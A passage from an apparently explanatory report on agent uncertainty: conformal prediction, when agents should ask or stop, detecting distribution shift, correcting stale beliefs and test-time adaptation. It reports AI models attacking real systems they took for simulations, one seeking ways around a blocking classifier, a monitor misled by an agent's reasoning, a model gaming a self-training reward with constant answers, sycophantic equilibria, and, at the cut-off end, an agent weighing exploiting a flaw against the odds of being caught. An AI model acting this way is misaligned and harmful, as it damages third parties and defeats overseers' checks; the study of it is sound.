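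Suppose 90 of the 99 machines were laptops and nine were servers, and that deployment is half laptops and half servers. Each laptop gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each server gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The laptops' weights add up to 50 and the servers' to 45. If the new machine is a server, it adds 5, for a total of 100. The cutoff is now the score at which the old examples' weights, added up from the lowest score, reach 90% of that total.

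If the agent is worse at judging servers, and the nine servers have the highest scores, the ordinary cutoff is the highest laptop score. It covers almost every laptop but hardly any servers, or about half of the machines in deployment. The weighted cutoff has to include eight of the servers, because 50 + 8 × 5 = 90. A new server has an 80% chance of scoring no higher than the eighth-lowest of the nine server scores. Nearly all the laptops are covered too, so the sets are right about 90% of the time again, but they are larger because the cutoff is higher.

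Developers usually have to estimate the density ratio, and the guarantee is only as good as their estimate. They can estimate it without knowing any correct answers by training a classifier to tell original inputs from deployment inputs. Very large ratios are also a problem. If a type of machine is 100 times as common in deployment as it was in the original data, a single new example outweighs the other 99 combined. No cutoff can then reach 90%, so the set has to contain every possible answer. For a machine unlike any in the original data, the ratio is infinite and the method doesn't help.

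Researchers are still working on these limits. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) guarantees coverage under every shift in a class that developers choose in advance, rather than under a single known shift. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on ratios with no upper limit.

This reweighting doesn't help when the relation between inputs and answers changes. If an administrator switches off the recycle bin on machines that otherwise look the same, each input is as common as before, so every weight is 1, but the old scores no longer apply.

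### Confidence in a long task

Most of these methods judge one answer at a time, but small errors in confidence compound over a long task. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 steps a 99% chance of going right if the earlier ones did. Its chance of finishing without an error should then be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the true figure for each step is 97%, the chance is only about 5%. A calibration error of 2 points per step, which would look excellent on a test of single answers, becomes an error of about 32 points over the whole task.

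Multiplying also gives the wrong quantity for some purposes, because agents sometimes recover from their mistakes. A developer who wants to know whether the agent will finish should therefore ask for its confidence in the whole task and compare that with the outcomes of whole runs. This takes many runs, since each provides only one data point. With 100 runs in a group, the share of successes still has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so a table with five groups needs about 500 runs to reach that precision.

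The agent's confidence may also depend on how and when somebody asks for it. Claude Mythos 5, for example, lowered its estimate of the probability that its target was real when an interviewer challenged it, although it had no new evidence. Testers who measured its calibration with one question at the start of a run would have learned little about its later estimate. They would need to ask at several points in each run, with more than one wording, and calculate the calibration error separately for each point and wording.

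Conformal prediction can work for long tasks if developers treat each run as one example. Separate runs can be exchangeable, but the steps within a run are not, because each depends on the ones before it. Zhang and colleagues used much the same idea to set their auditor's cutoff from the highest score in each successful run. With 99 successful runs, using the 95th smallest of these scores as the cutoff would limit false alarms to 5% of new successful runs, as long as those runs come from the same distribution. The cutoff does not guarantee how many failures the auditor will catch.

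## Deciding when the agent should ask, stop or go on

An accurate estimate of the chance of a mistake prevents harm only if it affects what the agent does. Suppose the office agent is about to delete a folder, and the probability that this is a mistake is p. A mistake would cause a loss L. Checking with the user first would cost c, which covers the user's time and the delay. Without asking, the agent causes an average loss of pL, so it should ask if

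$$pL>c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{L}$$

If the loss is 1,000 and a question costs 5, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.5%.

The agent has to apply this rule to its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If it estimates 0.2% when the truth is 2%, it goes ahead and accepts an expected loss of 20 to avoid losing 5 by asking. The opposite error is much less harmful. If it estimates 2% when the truth is 0.2%, it asks, and loses 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2. An unnecessary question never loses more than 5, while failing to ask a necessary one can lose almost 1,000. An agent that considers 0.2% and 2% equally likely should use the average, 1.1%, and ask.

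### Slow replies and dangerous pauses

People may take hours to reply. Plaut suggests that the agent do nothing in the meantime, or take a fallback action known to be safe. The delay adds to the cost of asking. If each hour of waiting costs 10 and the reply takes three hours, the question costs 35 in total, and the agent should ask only above 3.5%. Waiting costs less if the agent can do other work in the meantime.

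If nobody is available, the agent must either go on or stop. For a task worth 50, it should stop when the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%, which is ten times the threshold for asking.

Stopping can also do damage. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. If stopping at that stage costs 200, the agent should carry on unless the chance of a mistake exceeds 20%. It would have been better to ask before starting, when a pause was still harmless. Developers also need a different fallback action for each stage of a task, such as finishing the current step or restoring the last good copy.

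### Learning from a mentor without a catastrophe

The cost rule doesn't cover how an agent finds out which actions are dangerous. Most learning algorithms find out by trying everything, which is acceptable only if no single mistake is too harmful. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor instead.

At each of T steps, the agent observes a situation x_t and either takes an action y_t or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. The number μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability that the action avoids a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's chance of getting through all T steps. Its regret is how far this chance falls short of the mentor's in the same situations:

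$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here π^m is the mentor's policy, which gives the mentor's action in each situation. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

A low average risk is not enough to keep regret small. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps, where each mistake has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, has an average risk of only 0.05% per step. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

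The algorithm has two parts. The first, a standard method called Hedge, gives a weight to each candidate policy. At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that would have acted differently. At other steps, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers that policy's action. The second part checks this action before the agent takes it. The agent goes ahead if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a situation within a distance r of the current one, and otherwise asks the mentor.

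Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the check limits how bad each one can be. The check relies on an assumption called local generalization, which is that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

The constant K limits how quickly the risk can change with distance. A mistake that passes the check adds at most Kr to the risk of catastrophe, so M mistakes add at most MKr. A smaller r makes each mistake less dangerous but leads to more questions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, with the right r for each planned number of steps, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approaches zero as that number grows. The regret also approaches zero, which means the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor.

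How quickly this happens depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps allow an added risk of about 1% and about 100,000 questions if n = 1. If n = 10, they allow 52% and about 720,000. These are worst cases, but describing an office agent's situation would take far more than ten dimensions.

### What fails without each assumption

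The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows and that is not too flexible. The theorem covers classes with a finite VC dimension if situations are not too concentrated in small regions. It covers any sequence of situations if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

Without such a limit, an agent that asks less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To prove this, Plaut, Zhu and Russell divide the possible situations into many sections and choose the safe action separately for each, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and two actions, and K is 1. A wrong action then carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least nine tenths of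 the sections. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

Local generalization fails if a small difference matters a lot. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by size alone could treat a dangerous spot like a harmless one it had asked about. A better description of the spots would place these two far apart.

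The agent must also measure distances perfectly, which the same paper compares to having a perfect OOD detector. The detectors that Trinh and colleagues tested on CoinRun fell far short of this standard, and an agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one goes ahead without asking.

Finally, the guarantee only limits how much worse the agent does than the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe, an agent that causes the same one has zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. They must follow one fixed policy, because a mentor who changed their mind would give the agent contradictory lessons.

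This first theorem compares the agent with the mentor in the situations that the agent reaches, so it leaves out any loss from the agent reaching worse situations than the mentor would have. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues include this loss by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, in a world where some actions are irreversible. Their proof splits the difference into the loss from reaching worse situations and the loss from choosing worse actions in them. If an algorithm's regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, under the additive version of regret, the total difference is at most (T + 1)R. Since R approaches zero as T grows, so does the average difference per step.

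They say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. With many dimensions, the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps. The agent also starts with no knowledge, and they expect an initial set of data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

### Holding back without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. At each step, the agent either follows a policy that already works well in familiar situations or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. When the agent abstains, it doesn't see what would have happened, so an agent that always abstains never learns.

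The agent can measure how far each situation is from a fully familiar one, where the policy earns a positive reward. The reward changes by at most K per unit of distance, so the worst possible loss grows steadily with distance. The agent can then experiment where that loss is still acceptable.

For a run of T steps, the algorithm lets the agent experiment only up to a distance of about ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. The agent always abstains outside this region. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes and records the average reward in each. The agent follows its policy in a cube until the average reward there is negative by more than a margin that allows for chance and for differences within the cube, and then it abstains there. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average shortfall from the best possible choices approaches zero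 as T grows.

Some caution is necessary in this setting, because an agent that always follows its policy on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if very distant situations are common enough. But caution can't help if every situation is extremely unfamiliar. Suppose all T situations lie at a distance of T, and the policy might either gain 1 each time or lose about KT each time. Trying the policy even once could lose about KT, while never trying it could mean missing a total gain of T, so no method does well in both cases.

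Abstaining gives weaker protection than asking a mentor, because within the permitted region the agent learns which actions are harmful by causing harm. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model, any given loss becomes tolerable if the run is long enough. A factory may be able to tolerate a spoiled batch, but a customer can't tolerate losing the only copy of a database. Their model also assumes that abstaining is always safe, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is halfway through moving a database.

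### Robots that ask when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early practical system for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, for example, might see both a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability, and the system removes the unlikely ones using conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 earlier scenarios. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, but if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

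If the person always answers correctly, the robot can fail only when the right option is missing from the set. Guaranteeing that the set contains the right option 90% of the time then also guarantees that the robot completes at least 90% of its tasks. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by the step where the model gave the right option its lowest probability. KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

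However, KnowNo doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. Suppose it keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 50% each to two identical plastic bowls, the robot asks which to use, although either would do. If the model gives 92% to a plastic bowl and 8% to a metal one, the robot goes ahead without asking. Suppose a fire counts as 1,000 units of harm and a question as 5. An 8% chance of a fire is then an expected harm of 80, so the robot should have asked. Developers could require a higher success rate for dangerous tasks, but the robot would then ask more questions about harmless choices too.

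Like other conformal guarantees, this one can fail under distribution shift. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the same limitation. It applies conformal prediction to a model that judges which of a robot's possible actions fit the user's instruction. Its scoring penalizes leaving out any suitable action, so the robot asks about all the plausible choices rather than guessing what the user meant. *INSIGHT* (2025) instead trains a network to predict when a robot needs help, and compares it with conformal methods both in familiar conditions and with moved or unseen objects.

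### Too many questions

Plaut accepts that asking may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents. If 1,000 agents each ask ten questions a day and each answer takes three minutes, answering them all takes 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. He argues that developers should not deploy agents in high-stakes applications unless people can supervise them at least partly, but acknowledges that commercial pressure may lead developers to deploy them anyway.

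Most of the questions will also seem pointless, because when the chance of a mistake is 0.5%, the right answer is "go ahead" 199 times out of 200. Supervisors may start approving requests without reading them, or developers may train the agent to ask less.

Anthropic trained the released version of Claude Mythos 5 with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions and without the tasks that reward a model only for accepting failure. Employees found it much more usable than an alternative version trained with those tasks and without the penalty. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake, but has not reported the effect of the penalty by itself. Such a penalty is risky because a question can look unnecessary once the answer turns out to be "go ahead". If training penalizes a question by 50 when its actual burden is 5, the agent learns to ask only when the chance of a mistake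 exceeds 5%.

An agent can ask fewer questions without taking more risks if it asks about its beliefs instead of its individual actions. Once the office agent knows whether a machine keeps deleted files in a recycle bin, it doesn't need to ask again for every folder.

### Telling language-model agents to quit

Quitting takes less of a supervisor's time than asking, and language-model agents seem able to quit selectively. In a 2025 study that Plaut supervised, Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a test for agents that use tools. Another language model scored each run separately for safety and helpfulness, from 0 to 3.

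The researchers compared the standard instructions with two longer versions. One added that the agent could quit at any time, which raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The other told the agent it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or lacked the information or knowledge to act safely. This raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Safety rose more for the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, by 0.64 on average.

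Taken literally, the second version would make an agent quit almost every task, since nobody can completely rule out negative consequences. Helpfulness hardly fell, so the models must have applied a less strict standard. That worked well here, but a developer can't tell from these scores how much risk a model will accept before it quits.

The study also didn't test a safety instruction without any mention of quitting, so part of the gain may come from a general reminder to be careful. Plaut and his colleagues plan to add this comparison. They have tested the instructions on only one set of tasks.

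### Permission to end a broken task

In the 2026 intrusions, Anthropic's internal research model started looking for other systems after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic later replayed the run with added instructions that let the model end the task with a specific command if it believed a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid justification, and it would not be penalized for stopping.

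When replayed from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model ended the task within four turns every time. When replayed from the later point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of runs. By that later point, it had taken more than 100 further actions looking for a way to continue. Having done this work, or having it in its context, may have made the model less likely to stop.

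Reminders lose their effect even faster. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were part of its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. After one more turn of its own work, the rate was 55%, and after three it was 40%. Repeating the permission to stop could therefore help at moments when stopping is likely to be right, such as after a lost connection.

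The command for abandoning a task also has to work. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that attacked a third party had first tried to abandon its task, and it tried seven more times during the run. Every attempt failed because the test software was set up incorrectly.

Permission to stop is most useful when the agent can detect that something has gone wrong, such as when its target disappears. Claude Opus 4.7's own target was still running when the model attacked the real company, so it probably would not have used the command.

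### Supervisors who share the false belief

A question is less useful if the supervisor is likely to make the same mistake. If the supervisor misses a share s of the agent's mistakes, asking is worthwhile only if

$$(1-s)\,pL>c$$

If a mistake causes a loss of 1,000 and asking causes a loss of 5, it is worth asking a supervisor who misses 90% of mistakes only when the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%, and it is never worth asking one who misses them all.

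This could easily have happened in the 2026 intrusions, because the people who wrote the prompts also believed that the models had no internet access. If a model had asked, someone who relied on the description of the exercise would have confirmed the mistaken belief instead of discovering the error by testing the connection.

An AI supervisor can adopt the agent's false belief by reading its reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

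The wording of an agent's question affects whether a supervisor can catch the agent's mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a package registry is simulated. If it asks whether it may upload a package to the simulated registry, the question repeats the mistake, and a busy supervisor will probably agree. The agent should instead say that the registry has a genuine security certificate and ask whether the registry is real, which gives the supervisor something to check.

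### Agents that do not know they are unsure

An agent that is confident in a false belief won't ask for help, however good its supervisor is. Plaut accepts that an agent with the wrong goals might hide its uncertainty, and he intends his approach as part of training, not as a way to catch such agents. In both cases, developers can require checks for certain actions, whether or not the agent has doubts.

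Anthropic does this in one mode of Claude Code, its coding tool. A separate classifier examines each proposed action before it runs, unless an explicit rule already allows the action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try something else. After three blocks in a row, the software asks the user. Anthropic estimates that this classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In limited replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often looked for a way around it.

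The classifier would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions. Anthropic suggests that the run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block. The classifier would have made much the same mistake as the model, which thought the systems it attacked were part of the exercise.

The cost rule can help developers decide which actions need a compulsory check. If a mistake would lose 1,000 and asking costs 5, the agent should go ahead without asking only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.5%. To show that the chance is that low, testers would need about 600 independent decisions without a mistake under deployment conditions. For a loss of 1,000,000, the limit is 0.0005%, and they would need about 600,000. Hardly any developer will have that much evidence about wiping live databases, so an agent should always ask before wiping one,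 however confident it is.

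## Correcting an agent's beliefs after release

A belief that was correct at release can become false later. Suppose the office agent knows that every machine in a company keeps deleted files for 30 days. A software update could end this without changing the agent. The agent's operators would then have to notice, give the agent the new facts and, in some cases, update the model.

### Noticing gradual change

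A detector that checks one input at a time will miss a change in how often familiar inputs arrive. A two-sample test can detect this change by comparing a batch of recent inputs with a reference sample from before release. The test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution, and a low probability raises an alarm.

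In the invented server example, the evidence of a busy server appeared in about 2.4% of training environments and appears in 21% after release. The operators could set an alarm to go off when at least three of the last 20 environments show it. If nothing had changed, about 1% of batches of 20 would set off the alarm, but after this change about 82% do. The alarm gives the operators a reason to check how many environments are real, although it can't show that half of them now are. Once the operators have counted the real environments, they can correct the agent's starting odds directly.

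Text and images contain too many numbers to compare one by one. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) got the best results at detecting changes in the inputs by passing each input through an already trained classifier, which reduces it to a few numbers, and then applying a two-sample test to those numbers. They also found that a program trained to tell old inputs from new ones helps people see what has changed and whether the change is harmful.

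Testing many features at once causes false alarms. With 50 features and a 5% threshold for each, an average of 2.5 features will set off an alarm even if nothing has changed. A threshold of 0.1% per feature keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but the test then needs more data to detect a real change. Suppose the share of requests about servers rises from 10% to 15%. If the operators compare 200 recent requests with 1,000 old ones, the probability that a difference this large would occur by chance is about 4%, which is too high to raise an alarm. With 1,000 recent requests, the probability is about 0.07%, which is low enough.

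### Changes that only outcomes reveal

A two-sample test on inputs can't detect a change in P(y|x), the relation between observations and right answers. If an administrator switches off the recycle bin, the same people go on asking the agent to delete the same kinds of folders. The combined distribution is

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y|x)$$

and a test that sees only x has no information about the second factor. However many requests the operators collect, the test will raise an alarm no more often than it would have without the change.

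The operators can detect such a change by tracking errors, but only after they learn the true outcomes. Suppose that users try to restore only one in 50 deleted folders, and that 10% of deletions are now permanent. After 1,000 deletions, the operators know the outcome of 20. There is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 restorations worked, in which case the operators have seen no errors even though the agent has permanently deleted about 100 folders.

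The operators can get outcomes faster by running their own tests. Every night, a program could create a test file on each machine, delete it and try to restore it. This would reveal the change within a day, but the method works only for beliefs that somebody has thought to test. The list of assumptions that testers wrote before release is a good place to start looking for such beliefs.

Operators can detect some changes more directly by recording the version and documentation of every tool, and can repeat the relevant tests when either changes. Even a well-documented change is worth testing, because Lv and colleagues' supervised agent lost almost half of its accuracy when a tool pointed to its replacement.

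Notes that an agent keeps between tasks can also mislead it when they become outdated, because a search can still find them if they are highly relevant to the question. *PACMI* (2026), a memory system for language-model agents, addresses this problem by recording which notes depend on which evidence. If the office agent learns that a machine no longer has a recycle bin, the system can also find the dependent note that says it is safe to clear that machine every Friday. It keeps the old notes as a record, because the agent may later need to know why it deleted something.

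### Supplying current facts

The simplest correction is to give the agent the current facts when it needs them. A tool can read a machine's settings just before the agent deletes anything. For facts in documents, developers use retrieval, in which a program searches the documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the text the model reads.

Ordinary retrieval often can't distinguish current documents from old ones. If a company changes a policy's time limit from 30 days to 60, both versions match a question about the limit almost equally well. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions and answered 90% of questions correctly on a test of changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

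Even when the search finds the newest fact, the model may not use it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two open-weight models numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. Some statements were deliberately false, for example that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the models were supposed to accept them. When given the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with an older one that contradicted the newest, which in the *Figaro* example said that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote the play. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B, and in every error the model gave the outdated answer.

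Many of the outdated statements also matched what the models had learned in training, since Beaumarchais, for example, did write the play. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an old note from that of an old belief. But an agent with outdated beliefs will often face both at once, which makes the result more relevant to deployment. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest removing replaced facts from what the model reads, or clearly marking them as inactive. Retrieving more text does not solve the problem. When they let the search return up to 512 tokens instead of 64, the smaller model's accuracy on all 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was present every time.

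New information often makes an old belief false without referring to it. A user who cycles to work might tell an assistant months later about a broken leg. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such scenarios and asked about each in three ways. One question was direct, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumed the old situation, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan. The third was an ordinary request for which the change mattered, such as help planning the week's commute. Of the systems tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best got 55.2% of the questions right. Models often had the new information but didn't act on it, and they tended to accept a false assumption in the question. Their developers have since released stronger models, but an office agent faces the same difficulty if a colleague mentions a move to new servers and says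 nothing about recycle bins.

*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) found that models answered better with retrieval than when given all the documents at once, but that both methods could produce worse answers than giving the model no documents.

### Outdated beliefs in the model's weights

Sometimes a model has learned the newer fact but still gives the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined such cases in four open-weight models, and putting a date before the question produced the newer answer in 61 to 81% of the cases. The experimenters knew which answers were outdated, but a developer usually won't, and the paper's method for detecting these conflicts did little better than chance on unfamiliar subjects.

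A model's belief about today's date affects how it interprets everything else with a date on it. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this belief in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* by asking models for the current year and by checking which verb tense they used with different years. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" treats 1960 as past, so the first year for which it prefers "is" or "will" indicates which year it takes to be the present.

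After instruction training, the year a model gave when asked directly roughly agreed with the year implied by its verb tense, but the two responded very differently to correction. Stating a new year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6% of cases and the implied year in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with altered years brought the implied year to the target in one of eight models. Editing the models' weights could change either measure, but no edit changed both.

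Verb tense may be little more than a habit of language. A model could use the wrong tense and still correctly work out whether a deadline has passed, so these results don't show that an agent will act on an old date after reading the new one. But they show that when an operator corrects a belief, asking the agent about it directly checks only one of the places where the belief could affect behavior.

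Doubts about the date also came up in the 2026 intrusions. Anthropic's excerpts from its internal research model's reasoning show that, while testing whether the internet was real, the model considered that the date might not be June 2026 and that it might be in a "future-dated" replica. A model that partly believes it is still in its training period has an extra reason to treat genuine recent evidence as fake.

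### Tent and entropy minimization

Better documents won't help a network that misreads its inputs, for instance because a camera lens has become dirty. Developers can retrain the network on labelled examples from the new conditions, but these take time to collect. Test-time adaptation adjusts the network while it runs, without needing labels.

The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*. It makes the network's predictions more confident by minimizing their average entropy over a batch of n inputs:

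$$\min_{\gamma,\beta}\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_c p(c\mid x_i)\,\log p(c\mid x_i)$$

The reasoning is that confident predictions are usually right. Tent leaves most of the network alone and adjusts only its normalization layers, which rescale each feature z:

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

For each batch, the method recalculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the new inputs, then adjusts γ and β slightly to reduce entropy. Together, γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

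On small photographs with severe distortions, Tent reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating μ and σ alone reduced it to 17.3%, so most of the gain came from a step that doesn't involve confidence. On a larger collection, the error rate was 49.9% with recalculation alone and 44.0% with Tent.

Tent can also make a bad network worse. When a network trained on handwritten digits had to read photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent makes a network more confident in its predictions, and most of this network's predictions were already wrong. When a network trained on the house numbers had to read handwritten digits, Tent reduced its error rate from 18.2% to 8.2%.

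The reason is easiest to see with two possible answers. If z now stands for the log-odds of one answer and p for its probability, the entropy H changes with z at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p)$$

Reducing entropy therefore increases z if z is positive and decreases it if z is negative, so the network assigns even more probability to whichever answer it already rates as more likely. The agent that estimates a 17% chance that the server is real would move its estimate towards zero, although the correct figure is 95%. An estimate of 5% has the same entropy as one of 95%, so the objective can't distinguish between them.

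In practice, one input's prediction also depends on the others, because the whole batch shares the same γ and β. This sometimes helps. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) reports that entropy minimization worked almost as well on collections made up only of images the network had initially misclassified. In the first rounds, entropy minimization moves images into clusters close to the classes the network learned in training. After many rounds, the clusters drift far from anything in the training data, and accuracy falls.

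Confidence can become unreliable even without such a collapse. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that calibration error tripled after Tent adapted a network to noisy images. According to *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025), confidence rises faster the more distorted the images are, which is when the network is most likely to be wrong. This would be dangerous for an agent that asks for help only when it is unsure, because it would ask less often when it most needs help.

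Later methods try to prevent these failures. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes discarding unreliable inputs as the standard approach. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists other safeguards, including SHOT, which makes each prediction more confident while keeping the answers varied across the batch, so that the network doesn't give the same answer to everything. But this could do harm under label shift, because if nearly all of an agent's servers are now real, the agent should give nearly the same answer every time.

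### Language models that train on their own answers

Developers can apply a similar idea to language models by having the model answer each question several times and rewarding the answers that match the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that extended training of this kind raised the reward while accuracy on new questions collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A small model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for an unrelated physics problem. Because its answers were all the same, they always matched the majority and earned the full reward.

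Training on the majority answer doesn't always reinforce mistakes, though. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that when the majority answer to a new problem was wrong, it became correct after training about three times as often as repeated sampling alone would predict. Training on a question accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question, so unrelated errors have little effect. Errors that all push the model in the same direction are more harmful, and a distribution shift can easily produce them, for example if an agent mistakes every real server for a simulation.

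The way developers choose the training data also matters. If a model trains on random samples of its own answers, the average update is zero:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)=\nabla\sum_y p(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) finds that repeated self-training changes a model's confidence far more than its knowledge. Keeping only the answers the model was most confident about increased its overconfidence, though the paper tested this in only one training run.

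None of these methods gives the model new information about the world, so the model can't learn from them that the recycle bin is gone. Operators who have even a few dozen true outcomes should use those first.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Seeing true outcomes may not correct an agent's beliefs if its model is misspecified, meaning that the set of beliefs it can hold doesn't include the truth. With more data, such an agent will usually settle on the belief in that set that fits best, which is still wrong. Its actions also determine which data it sees, so a wrong belief can lead to actions whose results seem to confirm it.

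Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, developed this idea for economics. Let Q(y|a) be the true probability of result y after action a, and let Q_θ(y|a) be the probability according to belief θ. If the agent takes action a with frequency π(a), the best-fitting beliefs are

$$\Theta^*(\pi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\sum_y Q(y\mid a)\,\ln\frac{Q(y\mid a)}{Q_\theta(y\mid a)}$$

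The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a belief predicts the results of one action and is zero only when the prediction is exactly right. Because π(a) weights each action, a belief can be very wrong about an action the agent rarely takes and still fit best overall. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given a belief that best fits the data its own actions produce.

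*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI. In one of its examples, a user makes a false statement, and an assistant whose goal is approval can either agree with the statement or correct it. The assistant believes that agreeing earns approval with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, so its beliefs rule out a user who usually approves of both.

Suppose users actually approve of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. An assistant that always agrees gets 60% approval, so its best-fitting θ is 0.6. An assistant that always corrects gets 80%, so its best-fitting θ is 0.2.

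| The assistant always | Approval it expects for agreeing | Approval it expects for correcting | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 60% | 40% | Keep agreeing |
| Corrects | 20% | 80% | Keep correcting |

Both habits are equilibria, although correcting earns more approval. A million more agreements would only make the assistant surer of the 60%. An occasional experiment wouldn't help either. With p_S and p_H as the true approval rates for agreeing and correcting, the best-fitting belief is

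$$\theta^*=\pi(\text{agree})\,p_S+\pi(\text{correct})\,(1-p_H)$$

If the assistant corrects the user 10% of the time, θ is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, so it still believes that agreeing is better. It would have to correct users more than a quarter of the time before it believed that correcting them was better. An assistant that estimated the two approval rates separately would find the better choice after a modest number of corrections.

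If users approved of only 20% of agreements and 40% of corrections, neither habit would last. An assistant that always agreed would see 20% approval, conclude that correcting earns 80%, and switch to correcting. It would then see 40% approval, conclude that agreeing earns 60%, and switch back.

Xu and colleagues use a second example for deception. An agent can report a security flaw for a certain 10 points, or exploit it for 100 points if nobody catches it and −100 if somebody does. It should exploit the flaw only if the chance of being caught is below

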